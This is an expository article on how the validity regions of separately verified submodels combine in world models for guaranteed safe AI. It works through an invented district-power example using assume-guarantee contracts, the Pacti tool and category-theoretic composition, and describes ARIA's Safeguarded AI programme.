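# Validity regions of world models composed from separately verified submodels

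## What a validity region is, and why joining models can change it

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Such a guarantee has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

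Suppose an AI system sets the price of electricity for a district. Its world model might describe how much power households use at each price and how hot the supply cable gets as a result, and the specification might set a maximum temperature for the cable. The certificate would then prove that no price the system can set heats the modelled cable above that maximum. If the real cable runs ten degrees hotter than the modelled one on summer evenings, the proof is still correct, but the real cable may burn out. Rereading the proof will not reveal the problem, because the model is one of its premises. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a programme at the British research agency ARIA, writes that as proof search scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

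The guarantee is therefore useful only where the world model matches the world, and someone has to know where that is. For one small model, an engineer can find out by experiment. But a team that needs a world model of a whole district will usually assemble it from submodels, which are parts built and checked separately, such as one for the households, one for the power electronics and one for the cable. Two submodels exchange values, such as demand in kilowatts, through a shared set of variables called an interface. The builders of each submodel can state when to trust it, but it is much less clear whether anyone can work out from those statements alone when to trust the composite.

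### What "verified" covers

Balci (1998), in *Verification, Validation, and Testing*, describes verification as "building the model right" and validation as "building the right model". Verification checks a model against its own mathematical statement, for instance whether the programmer coded the equations correctly or whether the solver reaches the right solution. Validation compares the model with the world, which requires measurements. A cable model can pass every verification test even if its figure for how well the surrounding soil conducts heat is wrong, because that figure is part of the mathematical statement. The verifier in guaranteed safe AI also performs only verification in this sense and takes no measurements.

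Submodels described as "separately verified" may not have been tested against the physical systems they represent. *A System-of-Systems Case Study for the Verification of Composed Digital Twins* (2026) checked digital twins for a greenhouse through simulation and controlled execution traces, without deploying them on physical hardware. (A digital twin is a model that a stream of data keeps in step with a physical object.) The study acknowledges that its checks did not cover sensor noise, actuator delays or hardware imperfections, so "verification" in its title does not mean agreement with a real greenhouse. Its design does include a separate physical controller to limit the damage that a bad recommendation from the twins could do.

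Joining models also creates an interface that has to be checked. *Composability* (Davis, 2006), which discusses assembling military simulations from parts, separates five issues that people tend to run together. The receiving program has to be able to read the number it is sent. The number has to mean the same thing in both models, and that meaning has to hold in the particular context of use. The sending model has to calculate the number in a way that suits what the receiving model needs, and the assumptions behind the calculation have to be true. Davis's example is "the temperature", which might be the temperature of a surface, an average along a path into the ocean, or the air temperature on a battlefield full of very hot moving objects. Two programs could exchange the wrong one of these indefinitely without an error message. Only the truth of the assumptions concerns the world directly,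 and agreement between the models does not establish it, because Davis notes that the assumptions on both sides may be "consistent but wrong".

### Purpose, tolerance and conditions

A model is valid only to a given tolerance and within a given domain. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) defines validation as assessing whether a quantity in the physical system lies within some tolerance of the model's prediction. The model's intended use determines the tolerance. The Society for Computer Simulation's definition, quoted in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025), adds that the accuracy must hold within the model's "domain of applicability".

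These pieces together give the central definition. A validity region is the set of inputs, parameters and surrounding conditions in which a model's error stays within a stated tolerance for a stated purpose. Write *x* for the inputs, *θ* for the parameters and *c* for the surroundings, *m* for the model's output and *s* for what the real system does. Then

$$V = \{(x, \theta, c) : d(m(x,\theta),\, s(x,c)) \le \varepsilon\}$$

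The model's purpose determines which outputs to compare, how to measure the distance *d* between them, and how large the tolerance *ε* may be. The system's outputs depend on its surroundings, whether or not the model has a variable for them.

*Exploring Validity Frames in Practice*, by Van Mierlo, Oakes and colleagues, tests the simplest model of an electrical resistor, Ohm's law, in which current is proportional to voltage. The researchers put a real resistor in an environment at 50 °C, raised the voltage and compared the measured current with the model's. With a tolerance of 0.001 amperes, the model was valid from 0 to 48.1 volts. Above that, other physical effects matter, including the heat the resistor itself generates, which the researchers modelled separately. The upper limit changes with the ambient temperature and falls as the signal's frequency rises, so a region recorded as "valid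 up to 48.1 volts" is false if it leaves out the temperature.

A model's validity region can depend on its purpose as much as on the physics. In *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)*, Biglari and Denil (2025) studied a car that has to decide whether to change lanes on a motorway. They compared a simple model, which takes little compute and predicts the positions of surrounding cars by assuming each keeps a constant acceleration, with a detailed model, which takes more compute and simulates a controller for every vehicle. They count the simple model as valid wherever both models lead to the same decision about the lane change, even if the predicted trajectories differ. The resulting region can be much larger than if the trajectories had to match point for point. Because the method tests the simple model against another model, it establishes agreement with the world only where the detailed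 model already agrees with the world.

Nobody tests a model across its whole validity region. In *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames*, Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues (2023) distinguish the tested conditions from the region an engineer infers from them. They tested a constant-resistance model at five temperatures with a tolerance of 0.1 ohms. It passed at four and failed at 180 °C, so they inferred a region of 31 to 144 °C, the span of the four passes. The true upper limit lies between 144 and 180 °C, unless the model also fails at an untested temperature below 144 °C. When a model's documentation states a range, it is nearly always this kind of inference, which may be quite safe for a resistor but much less safe for a model of people.

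### From experimental frames to validity frames

The idea of writing such conditions down goes back to the 1970s, when the simulation theorist Bernard Zeigler introduced the experimental frame, a specification of the conditions under which someone observes a system or experiments with it. *Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication* (2023) describes its three parts as a generator that supplies the inputs, a transducer that analyses the outputs, and an acceptor that checks whether the experimental conditions hold. For the resistor, the generator would be the voltage source, the transducer would turn sensor readings into a current, and the acceptor would reject any run in which the room's temperature drifted from 50 °C.

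An experimental frame describes an experiment, but not whether any model passes it. Mittal and colleagues define a model's validity frame as the collection of experimental frames in which the model is a valid representation of its system. In practice, a validity frame is a structured record. The version in *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames* (Biglari and Denil, 2023) has entries for the properties on which the model can give valid answers, the software or hardware that runs it, how well it matches the real system, and the tests for establishing this. It also lists "influencing factors", which are properties of the environment that the model does not control but that affect whether its answers are right.

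One influencing factor in their lane-changing study is a turn signal. The simple prediction models assume that other cars stay in their lanes. When the car ahead is not signalling, the automated car changes lanes in the simulation. If the car ahead is signalling, the automated car stays in its lane in a fuller simulation that lets other cars change lanes too. The simple models have no variable for the signal, so checking their inputs cannot reveal that they have left their validity region. This is a problem for composites because submodels pass each other only the variables listed at the interface.

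The most recent step in this line of work treats a validity frame as a contract that states what a component assumes of its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. In their position paper *Validity Frames for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Biglari, Denil and Gomes illustrate this with a car's suspension and name fully formalising frames as contracts, and the composition of those contracts, as their main future work. Zeigler's idea is some fifty years old, and researchers building on it are still working out how to combine the records of several models.

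### An invented district

The following example, with invented numbers, illustrates the difficulty. Three teams have each modelled one part of a district's electricity supply. An inverter converts direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current, which reaches households through a feeder cable. An AI system sets the electricity price.

| Submodel | What it calculates | Range its team checked |
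|---|---|---|
| Households | Demand *D* = 300 − 4*p* kilowatts, within ±10 kilowatts | Prices *p* of 10 to 40 pence |
| Inverter | Feeder current *I* = 1.5*D* amperes | Demand up to 220 kilowatts |
| Cable | Temperature of the cable, from the current *I* | Current up to 300 amperes |

Assume that the teams validated their submodels against measurements and that the units match at both interfaces. Someone then connects the three submodels, with price as the only outside input. The household team tested prices of 10 to 40 pence, and the other two submodels passed their own tests. These separate tests do not establish that the composite is valid for prices of 10 to 40 pence.

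Nobody has any evidence that the joined model is valid at 10 pence. At that price, the household model predicts a demand of 260 kilowatts, 40 more than the inverter team ever tested. The formula *I* = 1.5*D* still gives a current of 390 amperes, the cable model converts that into a temperature, and the program finishes without a warning. Even at 220 kilowatts, the inverter team's limit, the formula gives 330 amperes, and the cable team tested only up to 300.

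### The rule for a chain

The simplest correct rule for models in a row is to allow an input if it lies in the first model's region and every output the first model can produce from it lies in the next model's region, and so on down the chain.

The words "can produce" cover the household model's error as well as its prediction. At 20 pence the model predicts exactly 220 kilowatts, which the inverter team did check. But the model is only accurate to within 10 kilowatts, so the real demand might be 230, which the team did not check, and 20 pence is therefore not an allowed price. With both interfaces taken into account, the allowed range is 27.5 to 40 pence, less than half of the one that looked safe.

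The rule is conservative, because a condition that no one has checked may turn out to be harmless. It can also be stricter than the composite's purpose requires, because each team chose its tolerance for a different purpose. Suppose the only question is whether the current stays below 300 amperes. At 40 pence, the household model predicts 140 kilowatts. If the true figure were 170 kilowatts, the current would still be only 255 amperes, so an error of 30 kilowatts would not change the answer. For a coarse question, the composite's validity region might even extend beyond the regions of some of its submodels.

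Ignoring the rule has caused problems in practice too. Van Mierlo and colleagues had a computer search for the design of a simple electronic filter, using library models of a resistor, a capacitor and an inductor. In simulation, the winning design matched the requirements almost perfectly, but when they built it, its measured behaviour differed significantly from the simulation. They found that the circuit drove more current through the resistor than its Ohm's-law model was valid for, and that the required frequency range was also outside that model's validity region.

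A check of ranges would have caught that failure, but it misses others. In *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024) want to test automated cars in simulations assembled from models with known validity domains, their term for validity regions. They assume that the assembled simulation's behaviour can be predicted from those domains, but add that this assumption is "not always valid" because coupled systems can behave in complex and unpredictable ways. In one of their examples, two computers each run part of the simulation, and the network between them delays the values that the models exchange. No single model's domain describes that delay. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026), a proposal for linking digital twins from different fields, therefore recommends validating each twin and each coupling separately, then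 evaluating the complete system with field data as part of the evidence.

### Five ways the region can shrink

At least five things can make a composite's validity region smaller than its builders expect, and all of them can occur in the district.

1. An internal signal leaves a range. A price of 10 pence lies inside the household model's region and still sends 260 kilowatts to an inverter model that its team checked only up to 220. An operator who watches just the price and the cable temperature never sees this happen.

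2. Errors add up. The cable team tested its model with measured currents, but in the composite the model receives a current that may be off by 15 amperes, because the demand may be off by 10 kilowatts. The heat in a cable grows with the square of the current, so at 200 amperes this alone can put the heating wrong by about 16 percent, before the cable model's own error comes in.

3. Feedback amplifies errors. If the AI system sets each day's price from the previous day's cable temperature, an error in the temperature alters the price, then the demand, then the next temperature; the loop gain is the factor by which one such trip multiplies it. A gain larger than 1 in size makes the swings grow until some signal leaves its range, and in loops where the error returns with the same sign, a gain of 0.9 lets a steady error build up to ten times its size.

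4. The composite omits an interaction. A hot cable might warm the cabinet in which the inverter stands and so change how the inverter performs, yet neither submodel has a variable for the cabinet's temperature and the interface does not carry one. Van Mierlo and colleagues mention the same problem on a circuit board, where components close together can influence each other in ways that the wiring does not show.

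5. A part behaves differently because of what it is connected to. Say the household team fitted *D* = 300 − 4*p* in a year when prices changed once a season. If the AI system now changes the price every half-hour, some households will buy timers that start the washing machine and the car charger as soon as the price drops, and the old equation will no longer describe them, although the price never leaves the range of 10 to 40 pence.

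## Calculating a composite's allowed conditions with contracts

Applying the chain rule to the district takes a few lines of arithmetic, because only one number passes between each pair of submodels. For a world model with dozens of submodels, a team would need a procedure a computer can carry out. The most developed candidate uses contracts and comes from computer science. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, trace it to Amir Pnueli's assume-guarantee reasoning, a method for checking a large system part by part. Each part has an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does. Engineers later built a design method on these pairs, which they call contracts. A datasheet is an informal contract in which the manufacturer promises a certain output voltage if the customer keeps the input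 voltage and temperature within set limits.

### The algebra of contracts

*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste et al., 2018) sets out the standard theory of contracts. Its basic object is a behaviour, which here means one value for every variable in the system. A behaviour of the district consists of a price, a demand, a current and a cable temperature. A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*) of sets of behaviours, where *A* contains those that satisfy the assumption and *G* those that satisfy the guarantee. A component meets the contract if every behaviour in *A* that it allows is also in *G*.

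Outside *A* the component may do anything. The household contract, for instance, has no implications for demand at 50 pence. Theorists often write this freedom into the guarantee by replacing *G* with *G* ∪ ¬*A*, where ¬*A* is the set of all behaviours outside *A*. Exactly the same components meet the new contract, which they call saturated. For two saturated contracts, the contract of the composite is

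$$G = G_1 \cap G_2, \qquad A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \neg(G_1 \cap G_2).$$

The formula for *G* requires both components to keep their guarantees. The formula for *A* admits every behaviour that satisfies both assumptions, and also every behaviour in which at least one component breaks its guarantee. Components that meet their contracts never produce the second kind of behaviour, so the composite's user doesn't need to prevent it.

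In the district, one submodel's guarantee can therefore ensure that another's assumption holds. At 30 pence, the household contract guarantees a demand between 170 and 190 kilowatts. A behaviour with a price of 30 pence and a demand of 250 kilowatts would violate the inverter's assumption, but it would also violate the household guarantee, so the composite's assumption does not exclude it. Anyone who sets the price at 30 pence does not need to check the inverter's assumption separately. At 15 pence, the households may demand 240 kilowatts without violating their guarantee. This is more than the inverter contract covers, so the composite's assumption excludes this behaviour.

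Some assumptions can be left out of the composite's conditions. If the inverter team had tested up to 270 kilowatts and the cable team up to 405 amperes, both submodels would stay within their tested ranges at any price from 10 to 40 pence. The user would then only have to check the household team's condition.

### Every possible output, or one helpful environment

The set *A* is still awkward to use, because it mentions demand and current, and the AI system can set only the price. Tripakis, Lickly and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Synchronous Relational Interfaces*, give a rule that yields a condition on the outside inputs alone. Write *φ*₁(*x*, *y*) for the statement that the upstream component may produce output *y* from input *x*, and in₁ and in₂ for the conditions under which the upstream and downstream components accept an input. Where the contracts do not change over time, an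 input *x* is legal for the composite if

$$\mathrm{in}_1(x) \;\wedge\; \forall y\,\bigl(\varphi_1(x,y) \Rightarrow \mathrm{in}_2(y)\bigr).$$

This is the chain rule in logical notation, where ∀*y* means "for every output *y*".

In an example by Tripakis and colleagues, one component passes *x*₁ on unchanged, a second adds between 1 and 2 to *x*₂, and a third accepts the two outputs only if the first is no larger than the second. Their rule for composing contracts requires *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂ + 1, because the second component might add only 1. Joining the three relations would require only *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂ + 2, which is enough only if that component adds 2. The restriction comes from connecting the components, since none of the three contracts restricts *x*₁ and *x*₂ in this way.

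The same mistake in the district would set the lower price limit at 22.5 pence instead of 27.5. At 22.5 pence, real demand is between 200 and 220 kilowatts and the current is between 300 and 330 amperes. Just the lowest of these currents is within the range the cable team tested, but a team that checked only whether an acceptable outcome was possible would approve the price.

Connecting components sometimes leaves no legal input. When Tripakis and colleagues connect the composite from their example to a source that guarantees *x*₁ > *x*₂ + 1, the resulting contract is unsatisfiable, although each contract is satisfiable by itself.

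*Interface Theories for Component-Based Design* (de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2001) belongs to a more optimistic tradition, in which two components are compatible if they can work together in at least one environment. Suppose a component sends a message over a channel, tries once more if the channel rejects it, and reports a failure if the channel rejects it again. The program using this component can't receive a failure report. The program and the component are still compatible under the optimistic rule, because they work together when the channel never rejects a message twice in a row.

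The district's submodels are also compatible by that standard, since a price setter that always stays between 27.5 and 40 pence is such a helpful environment. Compatibility in this sense means only that some legal inputs exist. Tripakis and colleagues define compatibility in much the same way, but their connection rule also gives the set of legal inputs, which is needed for a safety guarantee. The AI system that sets the price is the environment of the district's world model, so the verifier would have to prove that this system always keeps the price between 27.5 and 40 pence.

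### The district in Pacti

Pacti is an open-source Python package that carries out such calculations. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes the package's contracts as lists of input variables, output variables, assumptions and guarantees. In the original version, every assumption and guarantee is a linear inequality, such as *D* ≤ 310 − 4*p*. The latest release, version 0.4.0, dates from November 2026.

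The main difficulty is eliminating internal variables, so that the user sees a condition on the price rather than on the demand. Pacti first requires both components' assumptions to hold. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes these as the conditions under which the composite should operate. Pacti then looks for a condition on the outside inputs that, together with the upstream component's assumption and guarantee, implies the downstream component's assumption. Incer and colleagues prove that any such condition gives a correct contract for the composite, even if it is stricter than necessary.

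The inverter's condition is *D* ≤ 220. The household guarantee includes *D* ≤ 310 − 4*p*, so the condition holds if 310 − 4*p* ≤ 220, or *p* ≥ 22.5. The cable's condition is *I* ≤ 300. The current can be as high as 1.5 × (310 − 4*p*) = 465 − 6*p*, which is at most 300 when *p* ≥ 27.5.

| Submodel | Assumption | Guarantee | Resulting condition on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 10 ≤ *p* ≤ 40 | 290 − 4*p* ≤ *D* ≤ 310 − 4*p* | 10 ≤ *p* ≤ 40 |
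| Inverter | *D* ≤ 220 | *I* = 1.5*D* | *p* ≥ 22.5 |
| Cable | *I* ≤ 300 | Temperature, from the current | *p* ≥ 27.5 |

The cable's condition makes the inverter's redundant, and Pacti removes redundant inequalities from its answer. This leaves 27.5 ≤ *p* ≤ 40, so the region shrinks from 30 pence wide to 12.5.

The loss can be larger and harder to spot. In *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Rouquette, Pinto and Incer (2024) feed the output *o* of one component into a second that accepts values from −1 to 0.2. The first component accepts inputs *i* from −2 to 2 and guarantees that *o* ≤ *i* ≤ 2*o* + 2. For the composite, Pacti returns the range 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 0.2, which is one twentieth of the original width, and the new lower limit of 0 appears in neither component's assumptions. When they change the first component's guarantee to −3 ≤ *o* ≤ 3, no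 restriction on *i* can keep *o* at or below 0.2, and Pacti reports that the guarantee is insufficient.

Pacti also has a quotient operation, which takes a contract for the whole system and contracts for some of the parts, and returns a contract for the missing part. A team that wanted to keep the full range of 10 to 40 pence could use it to find that the inverter and cable models would have to cover 270 kilowatts and 405 amperes. The team could then extend the tests to those values instead of restricting the price.

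### An asteroid mission

Rouquette and colleagues also used Pacti on a problem of more realistic size, the early design of a small spacecraft's mission to an asteroid. The spacecraft cannot point its antenna at Earth, its solar panels at the Sun, its camera at the asteroid and its thrusters along a new course all at the same time. Each step of the mission has contracts for battery charge, scientific data and navigation. The state at the end of one step is the input to the next, so a mission plan is a chain like the district's, but longer.

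For plans of 20 steps, Pacti computed 10,200 compositions with up to 187 constraints and 95 variables, and performed 8,000 operations that merged the contracts for different aspects of a step. All of this took 97.8 seconds on a 16-core workstation. Plans of five steps took 16.3 seconds. The researchers then combined the 20-step plans with sampled mission requirements, such as a minimum battery charge, and found that 244 of 20,000 combinations were feasible. That search took a little over four minutes.

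The composite contract for the five-step plan required the battery to start with at least as much charge as the first step could consume in the worst case. The first step's own contract assumed only that the charge was not negative. Pacti derived the stronger condition, which the researchers call counter-intuitive, from the guarantees. A team assembling a world model would want this kind of result.

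The study is good evidence that the calculation is fast enough for systems of this size. It doesn't establish how closely the contracts match a real spacecraft, because the researchers sampled charging and consumption rates from ranges instead of measuring them. They recommend checking Pacti's approximations against simulation models.

### When the guarantee is about the world

To use contracts for validity regions, the guarantee has to refer to the real system. The household contract would then guarantee that if the price is between 10 and 40 pence, *real* demand is within 10 kilowatts of 300 − 4*p*. In general, the assumption describes the validity region and the guarantee is "the output is within *ε* of the real quantity". Pacti can calculate with such a statement as with any other inequality, but only validation can support it. According to Incer and colleagues, the 2023 version of Pacti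 could not check even ordinary components against their contracts.

The composite also needs its own error tolerance, which the price range doesn't specify. Suppose the cable formula gives a temperature rise of *I*²/1500 degrees, or 60 degrees at 300 amperes. The cable team found it accurate to within 2 degrees when they used measured currents. In the composite, the formula instead uses a predicted current *Î* = 450 − 6*p*, which may be wrong by up to 15 amperes. That error can change the predicted rise by up to 0.02*Î* + 0.15 degrees. With the cable team's 2 degrees added, the total error can reach 6.35 degrees at a price of 40 pence and 7.85 degrees at 27.5 pence.

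If the composite's purpose allows an error of 8 degrees, the whole range from 27.5 to 40 pence is usable. If it allows only 7 degrees, the usable range shrinks to about 34.6 to 40 pence, and at 5 degrees no part of the range is usable. Every submodel would still be operating within the conditions its team had checked.

Incer and colleagues use contracts in a similar way for digital circuits that store numbers with a limited number of bits. They describe each number by its largest possible value and its largest possible error, and each circuit's contract relates its input errors to its output error. In one example with two adders in a row, Pacti reported that the adders could not be joined, because the sum from one could reach 11.625 while the number format between them holds only values below 8. After the researchers limited the inputs, Pacti returned a contract for the pair with a maximum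 error of 0.1875.

The district's calculation is equally reliable if its premises are true. If the household model is in fact accurate only to within 20 kilowatts, the correct lower price limit is 30 pence, but Pacti will still return 27.5. It will also return 27.5 if the inverter team tested only in a cool room and left the temperature out of the contract. The algebra cannot recover an assumption that nobody wrote down, so its usefulness depends on how complete the written assumptions are.

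### Curves, probabilities and time

Many submodels have regions that linear inequalities cannot describe. In a second case study by Rouquette and colleagues, fuel carries heat around an aircraft, and the amount of heat depends on the product of the fuel's flow rate and temperature. Pacti cannot handle products of two variables, so the researchers fixed the flow rates, used Pacti to calculate the range of temperatures, and repeated this for many combinations of fuel flow, air flow, altitude and thrust. This gives exact temperature limits at each combination tested, but no guarantee for the flow rates in between.

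Another way around the restriction is to replace a curve with a straight line that never underestimates the temperature rise. Between 27.5 and 40 pence, the district's current lies between 195 and 300 amperes. Over this range, a straight line joining the two ends of the curve *I*²/1500 lies on or above the curve and overstates the temperature rise by at most about 5 percent. A maximum temperature proved with the line therefore also holds for the curve. Incer and colleagues similarly divide the response of biological sensors into an "off" range, a straight slope and a saturated range, with a contract for each.

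A different problem is that contracts may have to include probabilities. A household team would more plausibly claim that its model is accurate to within 10 kilowatts on 95 percent of evenings than on all of them. Pacti can treat a probability as an ordinary number. Incer and colleagues use it this way for a self-driving car approaching a crosswalk. They use a separate probabilistic analysis to relate the car's detection rate for pedestrians to its probability of behaving safely, and fit linear bounds to the results. From these bounds, Pacti derives the detection rate the system needs, about 96 percent at the shortest distance considered.

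This works if the analysis behind the bounds covers the conditions in which the composite will operate. If each of the district's three submodels is accurate on 95 percent of the same set of evenings, all three are accurate together on at least 85 percent of them, whether or not their failures are related. But an AI system that chooses the prices also changes what kinds of evenings occur. A household model that fails mainly at prices near 28 pence may pass a test averaged over many prices, then fail most of the time once the AI system settles on 28 pence.

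*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends Pacti to contracts that describe how a system starts, what holds at every step, and what must keep recurring. According to the paper, tools could previously calculate explicit composite contracts only in some logics without a notion of time. The household team's unstated condition that prices change only once a season is an assumption about time, which a static range of prices cannot express.

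Narter and colleagues' example of an emergency braking system shows how easily such conditions go wrong. The car must stop in an urgent situation and slow down at a lower level of warning. The design their example builds on assumed that the urgent situation and the warning would each clear repeatedly. Both assumptions hold even if the two alternate forever, in which case the car can never move. Narter and colleagues replace them with the stronger assumption that moments free of both keep recurring.

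The extension's computing time can grow quickly with the number of variables eliminated. In one family of test problems with true-or-false variables, eliminating two variables took 0.06 seconds, six took 27 seconds, and eight took more than ten minutes. Problems with linear arithmetic took less than 0.8 seconds for up to eight variables.

### Answers that are too strict

Because each contract covers its component's worst case, a composite contract can combine worst cases that never occur together. Incer and colleagues calculated a maximum error of 0.769 for a digital filter, but when they tried every possible input, the largest error was 0.688. In the district, demand might exceed the prediction only on cold evenings, when the soil cools the cable best. A composite of separate contracts for the households and the cable would still combine the highest demand with the warmest soil.

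The result can be far too strict. Narter and colleagues give an example in which an internal signal starts as true and then copies an outside signal with a delay of one step. The downstream component requires the internal signal to match a second outside signal at all times. This requirement is met exactly when the second outside signal also starts as true and copies the first with the same delay. Their procedure considers only a limited window of time steps, misses the connection to the previous step, and returns "false", meaning that no behaviour is allowed. When such a tool returns an empty region, the composite may therefore still have allowed conditions.

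These errors are safe if the guarantees are true, because they keep the calculated region within the region in which the contracts can support the composite.

### When each assumption rests on the other's guarantee

So far, values have passed in one direction. Suppose instead that the inverter's contract guarantees a normal voltage if the current is normal, and the household appliances' contract guarantees a normal current if the voltage is normal. Together, these contracts don't guarantee that both will be normal. Some appliances draw more current when the voltage drops, and the higher current can pull the voltage down further. If the voltage is low and the current is high, neither contract's assumption holds, so neither guarantee applies and neither contract is broken.

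The composition formula handles this case correctly. Write *V* for the behaviours with a normal voltage and *C* for those with a normal current. The saturated guarantees are *V* ∪ ¬*C* for the inverter and *C* ∪ ¬*V* for the appliances. The formula then gives the composite the assumption *V* ∪ *C*, which excludes exactly the behaviours in which both are abnormal. But voltage and current are internal variables, so no one outside the composite can ensure that this assumption holds. Eliminating these variables from the assumption leaves no permitted input.

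Incer and colleagues avoid the problem by forbidding two components to drive each other's inputs when both components' assumptions depend on those inputs. Tripakis and colleagues allow feedback only where a component's contract does not depend on the current value of the input the loop supplies, although it may depend on earlier values. Tripakis and Shaver's later paper, *Feedback in Synchronous Relational Interfaces*, discusses the options and difficulties of defining feedback more generally.

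A delay helps because it allows a proof by induction. Capucci and Myers consider Moore machines, systems whose output depends only on their current state. For each machine, one has to prove that a safe state produces an output satisfying the guarantee, and that a safe state with an input satisfying the assumption leads to another safe state. Suppose the inverter and the appliances both start in safe states and each one's guarantee implies the other's assumption. Their first outputs satisfy the guarantees, so both receive acceptable inputs and move to safe states, and the same argument applies at every later step. The mutual reliance is no longer circular because each guarantee depends on the present state and secures only the next one.

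The proof depends on both the safe start and the delay, so it supports a claim about the world only if the real equipment has both. A programmer can always insert a delay of one time step between two submodels to make a simulation run, but the real voltage and current may affect each other much faster than that. Capucci and Myers use category theory to extend the argument from pairs of machines to arbitrary wiring diagrams, which specify which outputs feed which inputs.

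## Category-theoretic composition in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA paid for that extension through grants to Capucci and Myers. Its Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to create a language in which people from different fields could write world models and join them. Much of the programme's theoretical work uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how things combine without specifying what they are.

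### What ARIA asked for

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wrote its original thesis in 2024. He wanted experts who are not mathematicians to be able to model the systems they know, such as power grids or epidemics, and connect their models across fields. In his example, a lockdown changes the pattern of demand on the power grid.

In the invented district, a lockdown might keep people at home and raise demand by 40 kilowatts at every price, so that *D* = 340 − 4*p*. The limits of the inverter and the cable would stay the same, but the lowest allowed price would rise from 27.5 to 37.5 pence. A household team that collected its data in ordinary years would have no reason to include a variable for lockdowns. If someone thought to connect its model to a model of the epidemic, the composite would represent the interaction that the household model omitted.

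ARIA's April 2024 call for theory proposals, which offered mathematicians up to £3.5 million for the first year, listed three ways in which models should compose. The first is switching between regimes. The district might have one cable model for normal operation and another for the hours after a fault disables half the cable, with a rule for when the second model replaces the first. In the second way, models describe systems that exist side by side and must agree at a shared boundary, as the inverter and the cable must agree on voltage and current. In the third, input-output composition, the behaviour of one system sets the parameters of another, as in the lockdown example.

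ARIA also wanted the language to express relationships between models. A simple model might reproduce a detailed one exactly, allow all of its behaviours and some others, or stay within a bounded distance of it. This distance is like the tolerance in the definition of a validity region, but it is measured between two models rather than between a model and the world. The language also had to support incremental updating, so that after changing one component, a team could update the composite and its proofs without starting again.

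ARIA hoped that the language would eventually be used to combine models of all the processes critical to protecting humanity from catastrophic risks into one coherent model. For early applications, Dalrymple looked for more modest problems that scientists already understand and can measure, and that are difficult mainly because they have many interacting parts. Each submodel should then be fairly easy to validate, which leaves composition as the main difficulty.

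### The change of course

ARIA funded 22 theory projects, but it changed the rest of the programme before the theory was complete. It had set aside £18 million for a separate organisation that would train AI systems to build world models and search for proofs. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said he had stopped the selection process for this organisation because general-purpose AI models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon gain many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's money.

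Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In the May 2026 thesis, she redirects the £18 million to the modelling and proof tools and keeps compositional modelling at the centre of the theory. She still wants one framework that can represent discrete control, continuous physics, chance and neural networks, and describes categorical and diagrammatic foundations as the programme's bet for achieving it. The theory teams are to deliver a reference definition of the languages "along with a library of composability results", but she does not specify which results.

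The first applications, however, are now in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, and ARIA's funding page invites proposals on a rolling basis for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Energy grids and supply chains remain later goals, and the programme is due to end in 2027. This order matters for validity regions because a firewall deals largely with other software, whose behaviour someone has specified, whereas no one has specified how households respond to a price. A successful firewall would therefore provide little evidence about models that combine physical systems with human behaviour.

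In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed Capucci's and Myers's projects on composition as active. Several other theory projects had closed, including one led by Ohad Kammar at the University of Edinburgh on the core representation for the whole programme.

### Interfaces, systems and the diagrams that join them

A "system" can be a set of differential equations, a random process, a circuit diagram or many other things. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) describes what any such notion of a system needs for people to assemble large systems from small ones.

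Every system has an interface, which one can describe without knowing what is inside. The household submodel takes a price as input and outputs a demand, whether it contains a one-line formula or a simulation of a thousand kitchens. A wiring diagram has an inner box for each submodel and an outer box for the composite. In the district's diagram, separate wires carry the price from the outer box to the households, the demand to the inverter, the current to the cable, and the cable's temperature back to the outer box.

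The diagram is an operation that turns any three systems with the right interfaces into one system with the outer interface, and it contains no physics itself. Diagrams can also be nested, so the whole district can become a single box in the diagram of a region. An operad is an algebraic structure for describing operations that nest in this way.

Operads alone leave out the relationships between systems, which Libkind and Myers call maps. One such map takes the thousand kitchens to their total demand. Running the detailed model for one step and then adding up the kitchens' demand must give the same total as adding up first and then running the simple model for one step.

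A steady state of a system is also a map into it from a system whose state never changes. At 33 pence, leaving errors aside, the household model settles at 168 kilowatts, the inverter at 252 amperes and the cable at about 42 degrees above its surroundings. The values match at both interfaces, so the three steady states combine into a steady state of the district. An earlier operadic approach allowed maps only between systems with identical interfaces. Libkind and Myers also allow maps between systems with different interfaces, and "double" in their title refers to having both composition and maps. Maps between the parts combine into a map between the composites when they are compatible with the maps between the diagrams.

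Libkind and Myers acknowledge that one can often derive only some of a composite's behaviours from its parts. Another of their basic ideas is that a system interacts with its surroundings only through its interface. This is true by definition in a wiring diagram, but in a real district it is an empirical claim, and it is false if the hot cable warms the inverter's cabinet. A diagram without a wire for that heat is still correct as a diagram, but it describes a district where the cable does not warm the cabinet.

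### A certificate for one submodel

Capucci and Myers add safety proofs to this framework. Their basic system is the Moore machine, which has sets of states *S*, inputs *A* and outputs *O*. The view function *v* gives the output for each state, and the update function *u* takes a state and an input to the next state. For the households, the state is the present demand, the view outputs it, and the update uses the price to produce the next demand. Because the model is accurate only to within 10 kilowatts, the update gives a range of possible next demands, which the framework also allows.

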